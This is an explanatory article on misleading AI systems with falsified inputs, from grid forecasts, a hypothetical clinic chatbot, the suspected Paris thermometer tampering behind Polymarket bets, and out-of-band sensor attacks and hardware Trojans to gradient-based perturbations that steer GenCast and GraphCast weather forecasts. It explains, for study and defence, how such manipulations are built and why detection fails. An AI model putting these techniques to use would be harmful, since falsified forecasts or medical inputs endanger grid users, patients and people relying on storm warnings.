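# Manipulating AI Predictions Through False Sensor Data and Chatbot Conversations

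## How can someone mislead an AI system without touching the model?

Many AI systems make predictions from data they did not collect themselves. A model on a distant server receives readings from sensors, phones and electricity meters, or facts a chatbot gathered in conversation, and turns them into a forecast, a score or a recommendation. Someone who cannot access the model can still cause a wrong prediction by falsifying those readings or facts. Computer scientists study this in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with attacks on systems that learn from data.

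Electricity forecasting is a good first example because one grid operator, ISO New England, has published its process. Weather is the biggest factor in how much power the region needs, according to its *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023). Thermometers and other instruments at weather stations take the readings, and three commercial weather services supply data for 23 places in the region. According to *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), the procedure ISO New England's staff follow, a forecaster feeds the weather data to several models, among them neural networks (programs that learn patterns from past examples), and blends their outputs with figures from similar days in the past. This produces an hourly demand forecast for the current day and the next six, with a first version due by 5:30 in the morning. Operators use the forecast to schedule power plants and plan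 the running of the grid, and no step after the temperature reading requires anyone to check the thermometer.

France shows how much false temperature data could matter, because so many homes there use electric heating. Jean-Baptiste Vaujour, in emlyon's *When the climate upends France's electricity model*, cites an estimate by the French grid operator RTE that each degree lost in winter adds about 2,400 megawatts to national demand. On ordinary days, RTE's day-ahead forecast is off by about 750 megawatts on average. If the forecast follows temperature as closely as demand does, weather data one degree too warm for the whole country would cause an error about three times the usual size. A single thermometer could not cause an error that large, and even the entire Paris region accounts for only about 300 megawatts per degree, too little to stand out from the usual errors.

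The other example is an imaginary clinic where a chatbot interviews patients about their symptoms, medicines and allergies, writes a summary, and passes it to another model that recommends a treatment. The second model receives only this summary, much as the forecasting server receives a column of temperatures.

### The basic terms

A *terminal* is a device at the edge of the system that sends data to a central server, such as the thermometer or the phone on which the patient types. The *backend model* is the model on the server that turns this data into a prediction, such as the demand forecaster or the treatment recommender. The clinic is harder to protect than the grid partly because the patient's account may be false even when the phone works perfectly.

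*False data injection* means giving a system false readings that it treats as real measurements. The *perturbation* is the difference between the true input and the altered one. If the true temperature is $x$ and the server receives $x'$, the perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$, and the damage to the forecast is $f(x + \delta) - f(x)$, where $f$ is the model. Text can't be subtracted, so in a chatbot conversation the perturbation is whatever the patient changed, such as "no allergies" in place of "allergic to penicillin".

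A perturbation can be careless or carefully built. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) distinguishes random attacks, which nudge measurements slightly, from larger and more systematic changes, and also describes an attack that shifts demand around on paper while leaving the total alone. Write $\Delta Z_i$ for the false change at location $i$. The attacker picks the changes so that

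$$\sum_i \Delta Z_i = 0.$$

Suppose the north of a city uses 100 megawatts and the south uses 200. If an attacker reports 120 and 180, the total is still 300, so anyone who checks only the total finds nothing wrong, but the operator is misinformed about where the power is needed. This can affect which plants run, where operators watch for overloaded lines and where they hold reserves. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026), which tests attacks on a simulated grid with six zones of synthetic demand, uses this distortion by place as its main measure of physical impact. It measures how conspicuous an attack is by the largest percentage change at any location, which in this example is 20% in the north.

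*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use. In an *evasion* attack, someone alters the inputs of a finished model so that it predicts wrongly, without changing the model. In a *poisoning* attack, someone alters the data a model learns from, so that the model itself is faulty. A false temperature that spoils tomorrow's demand forecast is evasion. If the same temperature stays in the archive and the operator retrains the model on it next year, it is poisoning. The clinic has the same problem if it trains a model on old transcripts, because the model can learn from a lie that once got somebody a prescription.

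Calling the false temperature "evasion" hides the fact that the model may be working correctly. The usual examples of evasion involve a model making a mistake. NIST, in a news release about an earlier edition of the taxonomy, gives the case of markings on a stop sign that lead a self-driving car to treat it as a speed limit sign. A better model would recognise the stop sign. But a demand model that receives 5 degrees when the air is really at 0, and forecasts the demand of a 5-degree day, has given the right answer for the wrong temperature. Training it to react less to a false change of five degrees would also make it react less to a real one. False sensor data can exploit both brittle and good models, and improving the model only helps if it is brittle.

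Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between *gray-box*. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. An outsider looking at New England's grid would start with gray-box knowledge, because ISO New England publishes the kinds of weather data and models it uses and posts the finished forecast on its website, but its procedure doesn't include the models' learned parameters. The clinic's patient starts as a black-box attacker, but if the chatbot allows restarts, the patient can try several versions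 of the story and see which one produces the wanted recommendation.

### Huawei's sentence from 2018

The *AI Security White Paper* from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, says that attackers can cause a prediction error in a backend AI system by tampering with the data a terminal returns or by holding "malicious dialogs with a chat robot". The paper is dated October 2018, well before large language models became the usual basis for chatbots.

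The sentence about terminals and chatbots appears in a list of examples meant to show that AI security risks exist in deployed systems as well as in theory. The list also includes files that evade AI-based detection tools and small stickers on traffic signs. Huawei gave no incident, citation or mechanism for the terminal or the chatbot. The kind of attack is also unclear, because the wording fits both a malicious conversation that passes a false fact to the backend model and one that ends up in the data for the next round of training. The Chinese edition, Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, is a little more exact, because it applies "deliberately" to the tampering as well as to the dialogue. The chapter on attacks explains evasion mostly through images and road signs, and does not return to terminals or conversations. Huawei's web page *AI-Self Security* repeats the sentence without adding to it.

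The white paper is therefore useful as an early description of the problem, but it is not evidence that anyone had carried out either attack.

### What an attacker wants, and the access it takes

Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, such as a forecast that is too low on a freezing evening or a recommendation for a certain drug. In their taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues call this an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces the model to produce predictions that serve the attacker's objective. Other attackers want to make the system too unreliable to use with confidence. This is closest to what Vassilev and colleagues call an availability breakdown, in which users lose timely and reliable access to a service. The taxonomy has no separate category for private gain because it classifies attacks by what they break, not by motive.

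An attacker who falsifies electricity demand data can push a forecast too high or too low, depending on the aim. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates attackers who alter a randomly chosen share of the historical demand records from which a forecasting model learns. Inflated records lead the model to overestimate demand, which may cause severe economic losses. Deflated records represent an attacker who wants to cause blackouts. Attackers may also want to profit from the electricity market. ISO New England notes that its forecasting procedure directly affects market operations, and a plant owner who earns more when the grid expects high demand would profit from a forecast that is too high. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of energy market manipulation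 through false data injection.

An attacker who does not touch the model has no control over its parameters or source code. The attacker still controls some of the input data, and may also control data later used for training or be able to send queries. Whether this is enough depends on the attacker's aim.

To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker has to control the right inputs at the right moment and have some idea of how the output will respond. Common knowledge is often enough to predict that response. For example, an attacker can work out without stealing the model that falsely high temperatures in January will lower a French demand forecast. Producing an exact figure is much harder and requires either near white-box knowledge or many trial queries. In one method Huawei describes, the attacker trains a substitute model on the original's answers to such queries, designs false inputs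 against the substitute, and then tries them on the original.

Making a system generally unreliable takes less precision than causing a specific error, but it usually requires control of more inputs. One bad weather station out of 23 will not ruin a regional forecast, and New England's forecasters can give less weight to a model whose results drift away from the others. Poisoning may require control of less data than one would expect. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the taxonomy, told NIST that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough.

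To profit from misleading an AI system, a person needs enough access to produce a particular wrong answer, a position from which to benefit from it, and often the ability to repeat the trick unnoticed. The dishonest plant owner first has to get into the flow of weather data. Forecasting servers often take this data from outside suppliers over external channels, where, as *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) points out, someone could intercept or alter it. The patient who wants a drug has a motive to give false data and doesn't have to break into anything, because the clinic's own chatbot is supposed to ask the patient for it.

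### Why the server cannot tell

The forecasting server receives a temperature with a place and a time attached. Nothing in that record shows whether the air was really that cold, the thermometer was faulty, or someone changed the number on its way. Under the ISO New England procedure, the forecaster checks whether the weather services agree, turns to National Weather Service and media forecasts when they don't, and reviews each service's accuracy over the past seven days. This would probably expose one weather service that had gone badly wrong on its own. It is less effective against a false reading at the source because, insofar as the three services draw on the same stations, their forecasts rely on the same observation.

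Comparing neighbouring thermometers also has limits. Bedford, Massachusetts, is 15 miles outside Boston, and ISO New England reports that temperatures in the two places can differ by up to 30 degrees Fahrenheit. A check that rejected readings whenever neighbours differed widely would discard true readings on the days when local weather matters most.

Errors in a grid forecast show up within hours, whereas the clinic may wait weeks for a correction or never get one. Grid forecasters follow actual demand through the day and issue a new forecast when the gap between the two exceeds 400 megawatts and they expect it to last. This limits how long a false temperature can do harm, although a power plant that takes many hours to start can't help with a shortage that operators discover that evening.

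A patient's sincerity is even harder to check than a temperature reading. Three patients might tell the chatbot that they take no other medicines, when one is right, one has forgotten a daily tablet, and one is hiding one. All three summaries would contain the same sentence, and the backend model has no other access to the patients, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

Deliberate falsification is therefore easy to confuse with ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy failures, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an adversary, but the data often do not show whether an adversary was involved. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high sends the same numbers whether it is ageing or has been tampered with. A bad forecast does not prove interference either, since RTE's forecasts miss by hundreds of megawatts on a normal day, presumably with unfalsified weather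 data.

Over time, deliberate errors can look different from accidental ones. A failing sensor is unlikely to give false readings only on the coldest evening of the year, and a forgetful patient is unlikely to consistently omit the one fact that would rule out a prescription. An attacker can choose the timing, direction and size of an error, and can also make it look like wear. The cause makes little difference to an operator scheduling power plants that night, because the forecast is wrong by the same amount either way, but it affects what has to be done afterwards. Replacing a worn-out thermometer solves the problem, whereas an attacker who loses access to one terminal can look for another.

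## Where can a sensor's reading be falsified?

A reading begins as a physical condition, such as the air temperature around a thermometer. A sensing element turns that condition into a weak electrical signal, circuits amplify the signal and convert it into a number, and software sends the number over a network to the server. The server may also take in another organisation's measurements. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. Early interference is especially difficult for the defender because every later step can work as designed and still deliver a wrong number.

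### The air around the thermometer

In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded a sudden evening spike in temperature. Météo-France, the national weather service that owns the thermometer, suspects tampering. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the readings to settle bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris, so anyone who could raise the reading for a few minutes could decide which bets won.

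On 6 April, the reading rose by about 4 °C at around 7 p.m., after averaging 18 °C that afternoon. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports a peak of 22 °C and winnings of $14,000 for one bettor. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) instead describes a bet on 21 °C that won $16,500.

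The jump on 15 April was sharper. Station data in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* show temperature readings peaking at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, declining gradually, and then rising from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. They also show an abrupt fall in humidity at around the same time. The temperature reading was back at about 16 °C half an hour after the spike peaked, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. On both days, the spike set the daily high.

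Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, each of which drew more than double the usual volume for Paris that month. One trader bet $119 that the temperature would go above 18 °C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). At those odds, other traders were giving that outcome a chance of roughly half a percent. The trader later deleted the account. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical amount and that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike.

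The fall in humidity suggests that someone interfered with the sensor at the station. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A hair dryer pointed at the instrument would have this effect. Someone who changed the temperature figure in a computer would have had to forge the humidity figure too. Météo-France told DL News that it had based its complaint on physical findings about one of its instruments as well as on the data, which also suggests interference at the station.

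Reaching the sensor would have taken little skill. Clubic reports that *Le Monde* journalists visited the site and found a one-metre fence beside a public road, with no camera watching it. Since the suspicions arose, someone has put a small padlock on the shelter that holds the sensor. Users of betting and weather forums suggested that a hair dryer or a lighter had been used to heat it. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company, told The Spokesman-Review that the precision of the second temperature jump suggested a calibrated portable heater.

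Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system, and prosecutors in Bobigny took up the case. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the national gambling regulator. On 16 July ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because it considers the site a promoter of illegal gambling. In its notice, ANJ said only that the sensors "may have been hacked". Six days later Polymarket (2026) said it was talking to the cybercrime unit and would challenge the block. Neither ANJ nor Polymarket mentioned an arrest or a confirmed method of tampering.

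Polymarket had already switched its Paris bets to a thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April. This did not solve the problem, because the bets still depended on one thermometer that Polymarket did not control.

The false Paris readings settled bets, but nobody has shown that they caused an AI model to make a wrong prediction. The case is evidence that a person with a motive can probably alter an official measurement without touching a computer. Whether such a change would affect a model's prediction depends partly on how the model uses the measurement. A five-degree spike lasting half an hour can raise the daily maximum by up to five degrees, but it adds only about 0.1 °C to the 24-hour average. The Paris spikes would therefore have barely affected a demand forecaster that uses daily averages, while one that uses the latest temperature could have taken in the full five-degree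 error during a spike.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike on the evening it happened, but user error was among the explanations they considered. Suspicion focused on gamblers only after the second spike, when people compared the temperatures with the bets and could see who had profited.

### Signals the sensor was not meant to measure

A heater warms the air around a thermometer, but the thermometer still measures that air correctly. Other attacks act on the sensor itself. The part of a sensor that turns a physical condition into an electrical signal is called a *transducer*. Transducers and the circuits behind them respond to more than their designers intended, and an attacker can use those responses to create a measurement of something that never happened.

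Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), organise the research on these attacks into one scheme. They write a sensor's intended behaviour as $y = f(x)$, where $x$ is the physical condition and $y$ is the output. For a microphone, $x$ is audible sound and $y$ is a recording. Any other route from the physical world to the output is *out-of-band*. They divide these routes into two kinds. An *out-of-range* signal is of the right physical type but is too strong or at a frequency the sensor should ignore, such as ultrasound at a microphone. A *cross-field* signal is of the wrong physical type, such as laser light.

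An input that is too strong is the simpler out-of-range case. Above some limit $x_{\max}$, the sensor's output stays at a constant $c$, so a bright enough light can hold an optical sensor at its maximum whatever the scene looks like. This blinds the sensor but gives the attacker little control over its reading.

Frequency gives more control. No amplifier or transducer responds in perfect proportion to its input, and Xiao and colleagues describe the real response as

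$$f'(x) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \cdots$$

The squared term is the one that matters here. Suppose the input is the sum of two ultrasonic tones with frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. Squaring the sum produces the product of the two tones, and

$$2\cos(\omega_1 t)\cos(\omega_2 t) = \cos\big((\omega_1 - \omega_2)t\big) + \cos\big((\omega_1 + \omega_2)t\big).$$

The difference $\omega_1 - \omega_2$ between two ultrasonic tones can fall within the range of human hearing even though both tones are inaudible. A filter further along the circuit removes the ultrasound but lets the difference through, because by then it is the same electrical signal an audible sound would have caused. Researchers have used this effect to give microphones voice commands that people nearby could not hear.

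An attacker can also falsify a reading when the sensor's signal is converted into numbers. The converter measures the signal at regular intervals, and a vibration too fast for those intervals appears in the data as a slow one. If the sampling frequency is $\omega_s$, a signal at frequency $\omega$ shows up at $|\omega - k\omega_s|$, where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $\omega/\omega_s$. For example, a circuit that samples 100 times a second records a vibration of 101 cycles a second as one of 1 cycle a second. Designers put filters in front of the converter to prevent this, but no filter blocks unwanted frequencies completely, so a strong enough signal can get through.

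Cross-field attacks depend on a chain of energy conversions. When an attacker shines a modulated laser at a microphone, the light heats part of the transducer, which moves slightly and produces a voltage, just as it would in response to sound. Xiao and colleagues represent all such chains as paths through a seven-by-seven grid of physical types: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. An attack is possible wherever a path leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical output. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones contain moving parts that resonate at particular frequencies, so sound at the right pitch can register as motion. Wires can act as antennas, especially when they are about a quarter as long as the radio wave. Some amplifiers then turn the alternating interference into a constant offset, which would make a thermometer read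 consistently too high or too low.

Distance is one reason these attacks are not more common. Sound and radio waves spread out as they travel, and in open space their intensity falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker ten times further away needs about a hundred times the power for the same effect. More power generally requires larger and more expensive equipment, which is harder to hide. A laser beam spreads much less, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight and accurate aim. Xiao and colleagues compare published attacks by effective distance, by the cost and size of the equipment, and by how much the attacker must know. They acknowledge that many of the demonstrations were done in laboratories and that other researchers doubt how well some would work elsewhere.

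Knowing enough about the sensor is probably the bigger obstacle for a casual attacker. Resonant frequencies and circuit layouts differ between products, so most studies assume that the attacker has examined an identical sensor or read its documentation. Most also assume that the attacker can't touch the target. In many of these studies the attacker can't see its readings either, and has to judge success from indirect signs, such as an indicator light or a change in how the system behaves. Under these conditions, making a sensor useless is much easier than making it report a specific value such as 21.9 °C. A person with a heater can use an ordinary thermometer to reach a chosen temperature, but has to stand next to the station.

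### Circuits altered before the sensor is installed

An attacker who tampers with a sensor before its owner receives it can avoid some of these limits. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone in the supply chain could hide a malicious circuit, or *hardware Trojan*, inside a sensor. Different companies often design, manufacture, assemble and maintain the same product, which gives a dishonest insider several opportunities. The circuit corrupts the reading only after the attacker sends a particular physical signal, such as sound, laser light or radio waves. The attacker needs no password or connection to the victim's computers.

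Hardware Trojans are an old concern in digital chips, where a rare command or data pattern usually triggers them. Adding one to a sensor is harder because the signal inside is continuous, noisy and easy to disturb. A badly designed Trojan would make the sensor less accurate, and someone might notice before it left the factory. Wang and colleagues also ruled out adding a processor, which would look out of place, and used only small parts common in sensor circuits, such as resistors, capacitors, diodes and simple logic gates.

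One of their two designs adds a small monitoring circuit beside the normal signal path, which draws so little current that it barely affects the reading. The circuit checks whether the incoming signal has the right features, such as frequency and strength, and lasts long enough. The required duration is longer than a typical factory test, so testing is unlikely to trigger the Trojan by accident. The other design adds almost nothing to the circuit but changes the values of existing parts so that a flaw of the kind Xiao and colleagues catalogue, such as an uneven response to high frequencies, becomes strong enough to exploit. This makes the sensor vulnerable to an out-of-band attack it would otherwise have resisted.

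Depending on the circuit, an attacker can fix the sensor's output at one false value, vary it over time, or permanently disable the sensor. A fixed false value may persist after the triggering signal stops, until someone resets or replaces the sensor. By contrast, the falsely high temperature reading in Paris faded within the hour. Varying the output is more useful against a system that would reject a frozen value.

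Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors that work on six physical principles. The Trojans responded to their trigger more than 95% of the time on average, and the altered sensors' ordinary behaviour was over 97% similar to that of untouched ones. Drift, background noise and response time changed by less than 5% on average. The design with the monitoring circuit never activated by mistake.

These results show that such a sensor can work and can pass for a normal one in the tests the researchers ran, but not that anyone has sold one. The study assumes that an adversary can get into the supply chain and past normal validation, which is likely to be the hard part for anyone but a well-placed insider or a state. A buyer could not detect the change through attestation, a cryptographic proof of which device and software produced a message, because the device would be genuine and running its genuine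 software.

### Equipment connected to the model

Most attackers will look for an easier method than rebuilding a sensor, and connected equipment often provides one. A medical device may consist of an AI model on a phone or server that takes its data from a glucose meter, a camera or a heart monitor, often made by another company. The model's developer may have secured its own software well but still have no control over what these peripherals send.

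*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system for people with diabetes. A meter measures the patient's blood glucose, perhaps every five minutes, and sends the reading to a phone. The phone forwards it to a model in the cloud, which estimates an insulin dose and sends it back. An insulin pump then delivers the dose automatically, or the patient reads it and injects it. An attacker could disturb the meter with electromagnetic interference, alter the reading on its way to the phone over Bluetooth, exploit a flaw in the phone, or attack the connection between the phone and the cloud. In each case the model would calculate a dose for a glucose level the patient doesn't have. A falsely high reading is more immediately dangerous than a falsely low one because it can lead to too much insulin.

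In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) manually analyzed 15 AI-enabled devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They judged 11 of them open to false data injection, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

For each device, the researchers looked for published attacks on the kind of model it uses. They also listed the third-party equipment and connections through which false data could enter, and looked for known vulnerabilities in them. Two systems that examine images of the retina, for example, use a camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. A breast-cancer detector takes its images from a hospital image server. A system that detects irregular heartbeats accepts data from portable monitors, and several diabetes products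 depend on the security of the patient's Android phone. The four devices outside the 11 appear to be those for which the researchers listed only a general connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet, and no specific flaw.

The researchers classed 11 of the 15 devices as open to false data, but they didn't attack any of them. They classed a device this way if they could identify a plausible route on paper, from a known flaw in a peripheral to a kind of model that other researchers have fooled. For about half of the devices, they had to guess which kind of model the manufacturer used. A particular hospital may also have fixed the flaw or disconnected the equipment. The sample was small and deliberately varied. Five of the 15 devices were for diabetes, whereas about three quarters of the more than 1,000 such devices the FDA had authorised by December 2024 were for radiology. The study is good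 evidence that the problem occurs across many kinds of medical device, but it can't support an estimate that 73% of all devices have it.

Mitra and colleagues cite an earlier study of incident reports for AI-enabled devices, which traced over 80% of the reported events to problems in acquiring data, such as missing or wrong measurements. These events were not attacks, but they show how often input data can be wrong even without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues also read the summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the FDA. For more than 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about how it had assessed security risks or had used a method the researchers considered inadequate. Recent summaries mention such assessments more often.

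These systems are hard to secure partly because nobody assembles the complete system until it is in use. A diabetes app may work with meters from several brands, each with its own weaknesses, and the person who connects a meter to the app is often a patient or a nurse with no training in security. The developer would have to anticipate every combination.

SAMD, a tool built by Hallajiyan and colleagues, is meant to help analysts find where a sensor's reading can be falsified. An analyst gives it a description of what the device does and a diagram showing which components exchange data. The tool first searches the product documents for the technologies involved, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. It discards any name that doesn't appear word for word in the documents, in case a language model made it up. It then looks up each technology in a public database of known vulnerabilities,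 takes the ten most recent entries, and uses a language model to pick out those that could let someone falsify the data. Finally, it uses a language model to describe how an attacker might exploit each remaining vulnerability to mislead the device's AI model.

The researchers tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices, including an insulin-dosing system and one of the retinal scanners. Every technology it identified was correct, but on average only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retained were relevant. The attack scenarios were 95.3% accurate on average, and the slowest run took a little over three minutes.

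False alarms are tolerable because an analyst can discard an irrelevant vulnerability fairly quickly. Missed vulnerabilities are more worrying, and precision doesn't measure them. A tool that takes only the ten newest entries for each technology could overlook an older flaw that still affects an ageing computer in a clinic. The 95.3% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used a language model to judge the scenarios, and a scenario that reads convincingly may still fail on the actual device. SAMD is best understood as a quick way to list attack routes for a human to check.

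### The network and data from elsewhere

An attacker who can't reach the meter or the phone may still be able to change the reading in transit. Encryption with an integrity check makes this much harder, because the server can detect altered messages. But it protects the reading only once the device has encrypted it, so a false reading from a heated thermometer or a compromised meter would still pass the check. The attacker can also connect software that imitates real devices, such as emulated phones, if the server doesn't verify the devices that connect to it.

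Some systems accept the same measurement through more than one route. The insulin-dosing system d-Nav, one of the 15 devices in the medical analysis, can receive glucose values automatically through the cloud from a linked meter, or the patient can type them in. Securing the meter and the network doesn't protect typed values, which depend on the patient's honesty and accuracy, just as answers to a chatbot do.

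An organisation that relies on an outside data feed usually has no say in how the supplier protects the sensor. Polymarket was in this position in Paris, where it could choose a different airport but couldn't improve the security around either airport's thermometer. Power forecasters are in the same position when they use weather data that someone could tamper with before it reaches them.

Many users can also depend on the same feed, and the attacker may care about only one of them. Airlines and pilots use the temperature at Charles de Gaulle to work out take-off distance and climb rate, and crews use it to decide whether an aircraft needs frost treatment. Hallali noticed the spikes because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically to clients at the airport when the weather meets set conditions. If someone did warm the thermometer, they were presumably thinking about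 a bet, but the false temperature went to everyone who used the station.

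## Why can changes no larger than noise alter a forecast?

The suspected tampering in Paris moved one thermometer by about five degrees, and people noticed. Suppose an attacker instead alters many readings, each by less than the instrument's usual error. No single reading looks wrong. Ordinary noise mostly cancels out, but the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the changes don't.

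A linear model shows this most simply. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, so $f(x) = w \cdot x$. If the attacker changes each input by $\delta_i$, the output changes by the sum of all the $w_i\delta_i$. Suppose no change may be larger than $\varepsilon$. To raise the output as far as possible, the attacker moves an input up by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and down by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the output rises by

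$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

An attacker shifts each of 100 inputs by $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the inputs have weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. If the attacker chooses every direction to raise the output, each shift adds 0.05, and together they add 5. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the output typically changes by $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Coordination makes the attack ten times as strong, although each input moves by the same amount.

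With $n$ equally important inputs, coordination gives the attacker an advantage of $\sqrt{n}$. For a forecast based on temperatures in 23 places, as in New England, that is less than five. FourCastNet, an AI weather model developed at Nvidia, takes in 20 variables at about a million points around the globe, so the advantage would be roughly $\sqrt{20{,}000{,}000}$, or 4,500. Real models aren't linear and their inputs aren't equally important, so this number shouldn't be taken literally. If one input carried nearly all the weight, coordination would gain the attacker almost nothing. But the calculation explains why a model with millions of inputs can be much more vulnerable than one with a few dozen.

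It also explains why a model can pass a noise test and still be easy to attack. For *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), researchers added random noise to the starting weather of several AI models. The resulting error levelled off in three of them (Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather) but grew quickly at first in Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Levelling off is reassuring about faulty instruments, whose errors are closer to random, but it is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker.

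### Finding the right directions

In a non-linear model, the effect of an input depends on the values of all the others, so there are no fixed weights to read off. The attacker uses the *gradient* instead, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes, starting from the current weather. For small changes,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta,$$

so the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ does the job that $w$ did in the linear model.

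The attacker first defines a *loss* $L$, a number that gets smaller as the forecast gets closer to the one the attacker wants. Then the attacker moves every input a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x')\big).$$

If a step has moved any input more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value, the attacker pulls it back to the limit. The gradient is slightly different at the new position, so the attacker recalculates it and takes another step, perhaps hundreds of times. Computer scientists call this projected gradient descent. It takes little computation because neural networks already come with an efficient way of computing gradients, which developers use during training to adjust the model's weights to fit the data. The attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradients to adjust the data.

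An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient by testing many changes, which is much harder with so many inputs. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried this on a program that finds hurricane tracks in weather forecasts. After an hour and a half on ten storms, the query-based attack had produced none of the tracks they wanted. They did much better by taking gradients from a substitute model, as in the method Huawei describes.

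### The attack on GenCast

GenCast, another Google model, is harder to attack because of how it makes forecasts. It represents the atmosphere as a grid of points, each with values for variables such as temperature, wind and pressure. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, it starts with the two most recent grids, $X^{t-1}$ and $X^t$, and a third grid of random noise. Guided by the first two grids, a neural network removes a little of the noise from the third, and repeats this about 20 times until a plausible weather map remains. GenCast then treats this map as the newest grid and predicts the next 12 hours. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can run the model many times to see a range of possible outcomes.

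Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, looked for small changes to the two input grids that would produce a forecast of their choice. They wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\delta^t,\,\delta^{t-1}} A\big(f(X^t + \delta^t,\; X^{t-1} + \delta^{t-1},\; j,\; n)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_v = 0,\;\; \sigma_v \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is an approximate version of GenCast's forecast $j$ steps ahead, and $A$ measures how far that forecast is from the target, such as a hurricane-force wind at a particular place. The conditions apply to each variable $v$ separately. The average change $\mu_v$ must be zero, so an attacker who warms some points must cool others by the same total. The standard deviation $\sigma_v$, the typical size of the changes, must stay within a limit set below the natural uncertainty in the data.

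The condition limits only the typical change across all points, so an attacker who leaves 99% of the points alone can alter the other 1% by $10\varepsilon$. The perturbation can therefore be no larger than noise when measured over the whole globe, yet considerably larger than noise in the place that matters.

Computing the gradient was the main technical obstacle. To compute it exactly, Imgrund and colleagues would have had to work backwards through every round of noise removal, about 200 for a five-day forecast. Instead, they divided the rounds into $n$ groups and used one representative from each. With two groups, the same forecast takes 20 rounds. They included both heavy and light noise, which kept the search stable. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it was accurate enough to find changes that misled the full model.

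A real attacker would also have to design the changes before knowing the current weather. Imgrund and colleagues suggest basing them on GenCast's own prediction of that weather, made from the two preceding grids.

Researchers created false forecasts of extreme rain, wind and heat for many places and dates. Altering 0.1% of the measurements was enough, which is a smaller share than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies. They could also hide real events. In a test on Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, they changed the predicted path so that the storm missed the city.

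They then checked whether a defender could detect the altered data under theoretically ideal conditions, and the detection rate stayed below 3.1%. The attack's constraints were designed to make the changes resemble ordinary errors, so a detector that looks for excess or biased noise has very little to find.

Larger changes are easier to spot. Deng and colleagues allowed changes of up to three standard deviations when they steered hurricanes in GraphCast's forecasts. They tested a detector on just ten storms. When trained only on normal weather, it caught three of the attacks at its most sensitive setting. After they adjusted it using examples of the same attack, it caught eight, but it still caught none at its strictest setting.

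Their experiments also show that an attacker can't produce every forecast they want. The researchers could erase Hurricane Zeta (2020) from the forecast or move its track by about 240 km. When they tried to move it 755 km, the original track disappeared but no storm appeared in the new place. GraphCast made 38 successive predictions from only two altered grids, so the researchers had little control over the later days. Hiding a storm therefore seems easier than inventing one at a distant location, which is bad for people who rely on hurricane warnings.

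### Does the attack work for anyone else?

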